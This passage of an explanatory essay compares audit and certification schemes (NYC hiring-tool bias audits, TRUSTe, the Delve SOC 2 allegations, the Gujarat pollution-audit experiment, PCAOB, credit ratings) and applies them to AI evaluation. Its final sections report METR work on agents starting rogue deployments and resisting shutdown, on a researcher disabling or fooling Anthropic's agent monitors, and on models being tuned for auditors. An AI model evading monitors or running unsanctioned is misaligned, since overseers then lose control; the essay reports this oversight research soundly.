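In the example above, 45 of 100 women passed. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected, the women's pass rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%. If all 20 were women who passed, it would be 65 ÷ 120, or 54.2%. With the men's rate still at 60%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.90.

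In audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling may explain this, and it can give more reliable figures for small groups. But employers set their own pass marks, so a pooled ratio may not describe the results at any one of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not settle whether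 an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

Vendors made broad claims despite these gaps. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green.

### The Comptroller's review

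The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. He judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). No court has ruled on the 17, but borderline cases do not easily explain so wide a gap.

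The department had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This made an employer that ignored the law completely harder to catch than one that made a mistake in trying to follow it. The law contributed to this weakness. Wright and colleagues note that it relies on complaints and gives the department no power to look for violations, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know is being used.

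This was mainly checkbox assurance, because posting a document met the requirement whatever numbers it contained. The impact ratio is also a proxy, since it measures who gets past the software and the concern is who gets the job. Because nobody knows which employers use these tools, researchers have no comparison group for testing whether the law has reduced discrimination.

Auditors knew which clients had not published their reports, and vendors knew which employers had bought their tools, but the law gave the city no power to ask either group for a list. Applicants, whom the law was supposed to inform, were in the worst position to find out. Even trained students often failed to find an audit or a notice in half an hour.

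### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met its privacy standards. It was set up as a non-profit, but its income came from the companies it certified, which eWeek called a conflict of interest.

In 2006 Benjamin Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared websites that had TRUSTe's seal with sites that did not. It used a list of more than 500,000 popular sites and ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for hazards such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

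The seal did not necessarily make anyone behave worse. Shops and download sites may be more likely than a local newspaper both to buy a privacy seal and to send spam. Edelman allowed for this by adjusting for each site's popularity and, roughly, its type. A later version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, covered only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

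A better objection is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were judging different things. A site could follow its privacy policy faithfully and still offer a program that filled a visitor's computer with advertisements. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* quotes a comment that TRUSTe did not handle cases involving software applications, an exception its site did not explain. TRUSTe could fairly say that it had never certified the software, but a visitor who saw the TRUSTe seal would probably not have drawn that distinction.

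### How a lenient seal attracts the wrong customers

Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, which in this setting means that the sites with most to hide have most to gain from a lenient seal. A site will apply if the likely benefit is greater than the cost:

q × V > C

Here q is the chance of passing, V is the extra profit the seal would bring and C is the cost of applying. Let C be $2,000.

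- A famous, honest shop would gain only $1,000, because customers already trust it. It doesn't apply.
- An honest shop that few people have heard of would gain $3,000 and is almost sure to pass. It applies.
- A site that secretly sells its visitors' addresses to spammers would gain $6,000, because wary visitors would otherwise leave. If the certifier passes nine in ten such sites, the expected gain is 0.9 × $6,000 = $5,400, so it applies.

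If the certifier instead passed only one in five dishonest sites, their expected gain would fall to $1,200, and most would not apply. A strict examination therefore keeps out some dishonest sites by deterring them from applying.

The difference in demand does not have to be large to produce a gap like the one Edelman found. Suppose 10% of 9,750 honest sites and 22% of 250 dishonest ones get the seal. Then 975 honest and 55 dishonest sites will display it, so about 5.3% of the sites with the seal are dishonest, compared with 2.2% of those without it. A visitor would do better to treat the seal as a mild warning. If the certifier had caught 45 of the 55, only about 1% of the sealed sites would be dishonest, and the seal would again be a reason to trust a site more.

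TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion. It said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site had to change its policies, practices or website before being certified. But a refusal rate does not show whether TRUSTe refused the right sites, and rewriting a privacy policy is easier than giving up a profitable practice. TRUSTe also pointed out that two of the sites Edelman had criticised no longer held its seal, and Edelman (2006) accepted this.

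### The Federal Trade Commission's case

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe over a separate failing. TRUSTe had promised to recheck its customers every year, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit (FTC, 2015). The final order, which the commission approved in March 2015, bars the company from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status.

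TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and did not admit wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, described the problems as isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The company did not dispute that it had missed reviews. In a news report reposted as PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), it said the missed reviews all involved customers with multi-year contracts and made up less than 10% of the reviews it should have done. If so, it had scheduled more than 10,000 reviews and carried out most of them. But visitors could not tell which seals were up to date, because sites that had missed a review displayed the same seal as the rest.

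Two of the evidence problems apply here. TRUSTe defended its quality with figures it had produced itself, and it treated agreement with a set of privacy standards as a proxy for being safe to deal with. The missed reviews are worse than checkbox assurance because nobody did even a superficial check. TRUSTe could have found them by checking its own calendar. The unreviewed customers also knew, but they had no reason to complain about keeping a seal without an inspection. Anyone, including TRUSTe, could have repeated Edelman's comparison with a list of certified sites and a set of safety ratings.

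### SOC 2 reports and the accusations against Delve

Software companies that sell to large customers in the United States usually have to show them a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accounting firm evaluates the company's internal controls over matters such as security and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the professional standards for these evaluations.

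The company describes its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor decides how to test each control, runs the tests, and writes up the results and conclusion. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. This division matters because the customer relies on the auditor's work.

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the company of faking much of the process (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have investigated with people at other customers.

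According to deepdelver, Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, and audit firms signed them without checking. The post also alleges that the platform gave customers pre-written minutes of board meetings that never took place. It says Delve marked some of the writer's colleagues' laptops as secure and their security training as complete when they had done nothing. If this is true, an investigator who asked for attendance records, as HIPAA investigators do, would have received records showing that everyone had completed the training.

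### What the leaked reports are said to show

The main evidence is a spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which (99.8%) contained the same clumsy sentence about scanning devices. This does not show that the reports were 99.8% identical.

Repeated wording in the company descriptions is weak evidence of fraud, because companies often start from a template. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve itself attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. The auditors' results are harder to explain by templates. Deepdelver says all 259 Type II reports recorded that no customer had left during the period, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data.

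If each company independently had a 90% chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. The same reasoning is much weaker for the statement that there were no security incidents, which also appeared in all 259 reports. If each company had a 99% chance of avoiding an incident, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time.

Some drafts reportedly contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in the description of its systems. Unusually, one company had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but its list of controls and test results still matched everyone else's. An auditor who had read the new description would presumably have tested some of the measures in it.

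Deepdelver says Delve told one customer that a draft is only a starting point. But deepdelver compared a few drafts with the final reports and found no changes apart from the auditor's digital signature. This is the most important comparison in the post, because identical drafts would matter much less if the auditors had then done their own work. However, the sample is small, and deepdelver chose the examples while accusing Delve.

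### Delve's denial and what has happened since

Delve denies the accusations. In an email to customers that deepdelver reproduces, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said that human error had made a document with links to draft audit reports publicly accessible. He called the claims about the reports false and told customers that their audits were valid. In April 2026 he and his co-founder, Selin Kocalar, called the posts part of a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik said the posts relied on fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve also says that it does not issue audit reports and that customers choose their own independent auditors, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026).

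Delve and Y Combinator parted ways at the beginning of April. Infinity Compliance reported that Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during fast growth and offered all customers free re-audits by a new network of auditors. The offer is consistent with the accusations, but a company might also make it to keep worried customers.

The AICPA says in a notice that it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It says it will act against its members if it finds that auditors broke professional standards, skipped the required peer review or had no licence. Delve acknowledges that the document existed and linked to draft reports, but the allegation that auditors signed conclusions they had not reached themselves remains unproven.

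### Who could have compared the reports

If deepdelver is right, Delve sold the preparation and also wrote the verdict on it, and its customers' buyers accepted the existence of a report as proof of security. The case would then combine two of the evidence problems. Deepdelver says quite a few large companies never look at the report and just "tick some internal box". *The Delve Scandal*, by the lawyer Lazzarotti, warns buyers against treating SOC 2 reports this way.

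However, reading the report carefully would not necessarily have helped. A buyer who receives one report sees a professional document signed by an accountant. The repetition is visible only to someone who compares several reports from the same auditor.

Peer reviewers, the accountants who periodically inspect other firms' work, can do this. In May 2026 the AICPA told them that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says reviewers who see warning signs may need to select several audits, often about five, and compare them. If they find an audit firm used identical reports, risk assessments and tests for different clients, they should treat the work as failing to meet professional standards. The guidance describes the pattern that deepdelver claims to have found, though it does not mention Delve.

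Customers had warning signs too. Deepdelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000 and ended up offering a SOC 2 report, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test for $6,000. Even if the report and certification were free, that would be $30 an hour for the specialists who try to break into the system. The writer admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and said nothing when the software gave a buyer false answers. A customer who wants the certificate more than the security has little reason to report a seller who makes it easy to get.

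Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) claims that people in the trade had reported weak audit firms several times and that the firms kept their licences. Probo competes with Delve for customers, so its account needs independent support. Another vendor's blog post, Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, points out that a new firm can sell audits before any peer reviewer has examined its work.

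### Whether better enforcement would have been enough

A supporter of certification could argue, with good reason, that the idea is sound and these schemes simply lacked enforcement. New York's department found one possible violation where the Comptroller found 17. TRUSTe broke its promise to recheck its customers. The AICPA's standards already forbid what deepdelver describes, so new rules would add little if nobody checked whether auditors followed the existing ones.

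Edelman also compared TRUSTe with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements and seems to have done better. This fits the theory, since a certifier that turns away more dishonest applicants should end up with more trustworthy customers. One rival seal is weak evidence, and the companies that chose BBBOnline may have been more reliable to begin with. That prior difference matters little to a visitor, because a seal that only sorts honest sites from dishonest ones is still useful, even if it has never improved a website.

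But enforcement cannot fix a rule that requires the wrong thing. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of the problems they found in New York to employers or auditors who broke the rules. An auditor who tests random scores because there is too little real data may be acting within the law, and so may an employer that posts a low impact ratio and keeps using the tool. Fining every employer that failed to publish an audit would have produced more audits with the same gaps. The missed reviews do not explain Edelman's result either, because the sites he singled out held the seal in January 2006, at the start of the period covered by the FTC's complaint.

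The remedies for SOC 2 also need testing. In the Journal of Accountancy article, an AICPA director writes that the institute's programme for checking its peer reviewers "has proved effective" since the mid-2010s, but gives no figures. The AICPA could have reviewers inspect one file at each of 50 audit firms and five files at each of another 50, then compare how often each method uncovers copied work.

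## Experiments and records on who pays the auditor

The websites that displayed TRUSTe's seal and the start-ups that bought audits through Delve paid for examinations they hoped to pass. An examiner who gives such a customer bad news may lose the business. To learn whether this risk affects what examiners report, a researcher has to change who pays and compare the reports with the facts, as economists did at factories in western India.

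### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Most of the plants in the experiment made textiles. Under the usual system, each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and files a report. The rules included safeguards that barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

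Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the required visits and laboratory tests cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

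The researchers and the board tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment included all 473 small and medium-sized plants that they found eligible for a private audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
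- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

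Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the usual system. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates:

| | Usual system | New system |
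|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80%.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors under the usual system reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A reading just below the limit attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one, and an auditor can write it down without taking a sample.

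Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system, so the result can't be due to honest firms volunteering for that system. This matters for any scheme that relies on accrediting good auditors, because a firm that reported accurately at one plant would report less accurately at another.

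The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audit visits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could easily have been chance.

The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's records suggest this was because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

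The evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence that pollution fell. The pollution result depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, close to what chance could produce. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had a record of violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, but the benefit estimate depends on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does.

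### Which part of the new system worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. There were too few plants to test the parts separately. There is also good reason to think the parts depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have picked lenient ones even with fees paid from a central pool. An auditor who received a higher fee without any checks could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. The old fee would not have covered the laboratory tests, even if auditors had been randomly assigned.

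The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which helps separate its effect from theirs. In the first year, auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution than the others, so random assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements seem to have had some effect without a bonus. Their reported readings drifted down over that year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the bonus began. Some of these auditors were probably still understating pollution before the bonus, because a reward for accuracy would not have changed readings that were already accurate.

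This inference is weaker than the main result because every auditor under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time. To explain the formula, the researchers also applied it to each auditor's first-year readings, so some auditors may have improved because they learned how inaccurate they had been. The group of auditors taking part also changed between the two years.

The regulator kept much of the design. Its January 2015 scheme provided for random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*. 3ie helped fund the study, so it has an interest in showing that the study had influence. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade over a longer period, for instance if the people who repeat the measurements start colluding with the auditors.

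### Financial auditing after Enron

The United States made a more limited change to financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it would have risked losing $52 million a year.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. But companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, argued for making companies change auditors periodically, but that the proposal failed.

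PCAOB inspectors look for audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Such a finding doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors choose most of the audits because they seem risky, so the results probably overstate how common poor work is. They found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). In a separate programme for the auditors of brokerage firms, they faulted 66% of the audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

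The combined deficiency rate of the four largest firms rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. None of this shows whether the act improved auditing, because the PCAOB did not exist before the act and has no earlier figures for comparison.

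George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, doubts the latest improvement. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14–17%. The SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget before the results came out. Audit firms can also contest draft findings privately. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings at the firms' request, but says this is speculation. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

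A fall in the deficiency rate could mean that auditors improved or that inspectors became more lenient, just as a fall in clicks could mean that staff were better trained or that the phishing emails were easier to spot. The PCAOB could find out which happened by having the same inspectors grade a mix of audit files from 2023 and 2025, with the dates and firms' names removed as far as possible. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would need protection from the companies it inspects and from political pressure.

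### When bond issuers started paying for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

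Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P changed its payment model, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. A change in the economy probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

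The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The increase occurred only among bonds where the conflict of interest was likely to be greater, which Jiang and colleagues (2012) identify in the published version as those with higher expected rating fees or lower credit quality.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the same changes and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies paid by investors. This may be because a company tells more to an agency it has hired. Both findings could be true, since an agency with inside information might predict defaults better overall and still favour the customers who pay most. AI auditing has a similar trade-off, because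 a developer may be more open with an evaluator it has chosen.

### Who else could pay for AI audits

AI assessment organisations currently live on a mixture of charitable grants and payments from frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up approving whatever they are shown, and that the bias can be unconscious. They list several other possible payers. The advantages and conflicts in this table are partly theirs and partly inferences from the other markets:

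| Who pays | Possible advantage | Conflict that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may welcome findings that justify a higher premium |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer cannot withhold the fee | Politicians may cut the fund or press for lenient results |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work | They bear some of the harm | Each would prefer that another customer paid |
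| A levy on the whole industry | A small charge could pay for many audits | An industry body may favour lenient auditors |

Changing the payer can replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated companies on behalf of an agency paid by investors. They gave higher ratings when an important client would profit from a rise in the company's value, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's own investors were more sophisticated, which suggests that informed readers can restrain a rater.

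A fund also does little good if the developer still chooses the auditor. If developers paid into a pool but each picked the approved firm that the pool would pay, firms known for leniency would still get more work. Assignment by a third party would remove that advantage. The Gujarat experiment randomly assigned plants to willing auditors, in proportion to how many plants each could handle. For AI, a regulator might draw at random from a short list of firms with the right expertise and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest involving a competitor.

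Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence about the alternatives. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

### Depending on a developer for access

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to test a model before release or to examine how the developer trained it. Developers mostly give this permission voluntarily, and they have considerable influence over what an evaluator may test, when, and how much it may publish. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model.

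Access is valuable to a non-profit in several ways. It makes the group's research possible, attracts skilled staff and persuades donors that the group matters. Suppose a harsh report raises the chance of losing the developer's cooperation by p. Let F be the future fees at stake and A the value of future access. If the evaluator softens the report, let q be the chance that somebody finds out and R the damage to its reputation. An evaluator who considered only its own interests would soften the report if:

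p × (F + A) > q × R

An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose money if the developer withdraws access. Suppose access is worth $2 million in grants, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. An honest, harsh report then has an expected cost of $400,000. If softening the report carries a 10% chance of discovery and discovery would do $3 million of damage, softening has an expected cost of $300,000. The evaluator would save an expected $100,000 by softening the report, even though the developer has never paid it anything.

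Many people who evaluate AI took the job because they worry about its dangers, and they may accept losing access. Nobody has measured how often access affects what they write. An evaluator could yield to the pressure without lying, for example by describing a weakness in milder words, agreeing not to test an awkward subject, or leaving a result for a later paper. Readers would find this hard to detect, because the contracts are usually private and often limit what evaluators can disclose.

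A pooled fund would not solve this problem, but a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw would help, as would standard terms on publication. Some laws now contain rules on auditors' independence, but the Gujarat experiment shows that a legal duty is not enough on its own. The board could close a plant that failed to submit its audit, yet about 30% of the plants submitted none in each year of the experiment. Some of these plants were not covered by the rule, but others risked closure.

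### The case for letting companies choose

Random assignment requires a good supply of auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and they all took the same kinds of sample. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations and public institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and these people specialise in different risks. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. If only two teams can test for a particular danger, choosing between them at random offers little protection, and a regulator may be reluctant to dismiss either one for poor work. Auditors could widen the choice by forming consortia or hiring specialists as subcontractors.

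Changing auditors is also expensive. A new financial auditor has to learn the company's books, and a new AI auditor would have to learn how a developer's models, computer systems and internal rules fit together. Each change would give more people access to confidential information. Duflo and colleagues suggest that complex industries might assign an auditor for several years instead of one.

Since 2019, South Korea has required a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years to accept one appointed by the regulator for the next three. Kim and Kim found that these appointments were associated with better financial reporting, which they measured mainly by whether companies artificially smoothed their profits. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

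The average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. Companies complained about the expense. Some of the increase may have paid for necessary work, since auditors also spent more time on each company, but an appointed auditor has less reason to keep its price down. Herald Business reported that when companies began choosing their own auditors again in 2023, large accounting firms undercut one another to win them. Accounting firms said that quality was suffering, though they would also gain from higher fees.

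Reputation can keep auditors honest only if customers eventually learn which audits were wrong, and with AI, a false assurance about a rare failure might go unnoticed for years. Some people would still rather rely on reputation, because an auditor that approves a dangerous product may lose every other client, and a large firm should not risk that to please one customer. Duflo and colleagues accept that this incentive can be stronger in a market with a few big firms, and a companion study found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and its reputation did not protect Enron's investors.

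### What a second AI audit team could check

The Gujarat system depended on having something definite to measure. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a college could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. Some claims about AI are nearly as easy to check. If an auditor reports that a model gave harmful answers to 12 of 1,000 prompts, a second team can run the same prompts on the same version, regrade the answers without seeing the first team's marks, and compare the totals. The answers will vary somewhat between runs, but the second team can allow for that statistically.

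Other conclusions can't be checked against an agreed reading. Two teams might examine a developer's safeguards against helping with biological weapons and disagree about whether they are adequate, perhaps because one found better attacks or is more cautious. If a regulator paid them for agreeing with each other, each would have a reason to give the answer it expected from the other. A second team could still check that the first had run the tests it described, kept the records and reported its failures. This check would catch invented results, which were a large part of the problem in Gujarat, but not poor judgement.

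Testing auditors on known flaws, as Kaur recommends for red teams, could fill part of this gap. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on a similar contract, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could give auditors several copies of a model, some with a planted weakness and some without, and pay them more for telling the copies apart. Without the unaltered copies, auditors could earn the bonus by raising an alarm every time. But engineers can plant only weaknesses they have thought of, so an auditor who did well might still miss a new kind.

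Unannounced checks would also help. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, but they did not know when the colleges would come. An AI developer could similarly prepare a more careful version of its model for the auditor. A second team could test the public product through ordinary customer accounts, but this would not cover models the developer uses only internally.

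Even accurate audits might not reduce harm unless somebody acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat board had cut off utilities at least once to about one in ten of the plants. That power gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up when auditors began reporting honestly. An AI developer that could release its model whatever the auditor found would be more like the plants just over the limit, which hardly reduced their pollution.

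## Outside reviews of the leading AI developers

Few people outside a frontier developer see its unreleased models or internal safety records. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has seen some of both. It has reviewed Anthropic several times since October 2025. It publishes enough about its terms to show how freely an evaluator can criticise a company whose permission it needs.

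### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic argued that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company wrote a full internal version and published a redacted one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the internal version on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

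The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models the right goals. A developer can lose that kind of safety by building a more capable model. The verdict also described the models of July, so it was three months old when it was published.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have missed it, Anthropic's finding of low risk is weak evidence, for the same reason that a clean result from a poor red team is.

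The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have had too favourable an impression and no way to correct it. In its review, METR told the public about this gap but did not say what the examples were.

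The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own document and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was sound, but not whether Anthropic had its facts right. If the company had overlooked a serious incident, or left one out of the internal version, the reviewers would probably not have known.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and says that none altered a conclusion. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism on this occasion. But even an unused veto can affect a text, because the writers know about it from the start.

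### Other findings that developers might not have wanted

METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers had also seen non-public material.

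Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied the AI agents that the companies used internally and asked whether some of them could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

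As part of this work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model and trying to evade the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors can often read an AI agent's written reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade them.

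In its progress report, METR calls the pilot "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. METR wrote the report for its funders, so this description deserves the same caution as a training company's praise for its own course. The findings are more persuasive because they include results both unfavorable and favorable to the companies.

OpenAI has also allowed deep access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks inside the company revealed new vulnerabilities in its monitoring of AI agents.

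### More access and more redaction

METR's most detailed work at Anthropic was about how fast the company is improving its models. METR staff spent about 28 person-weeks there between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

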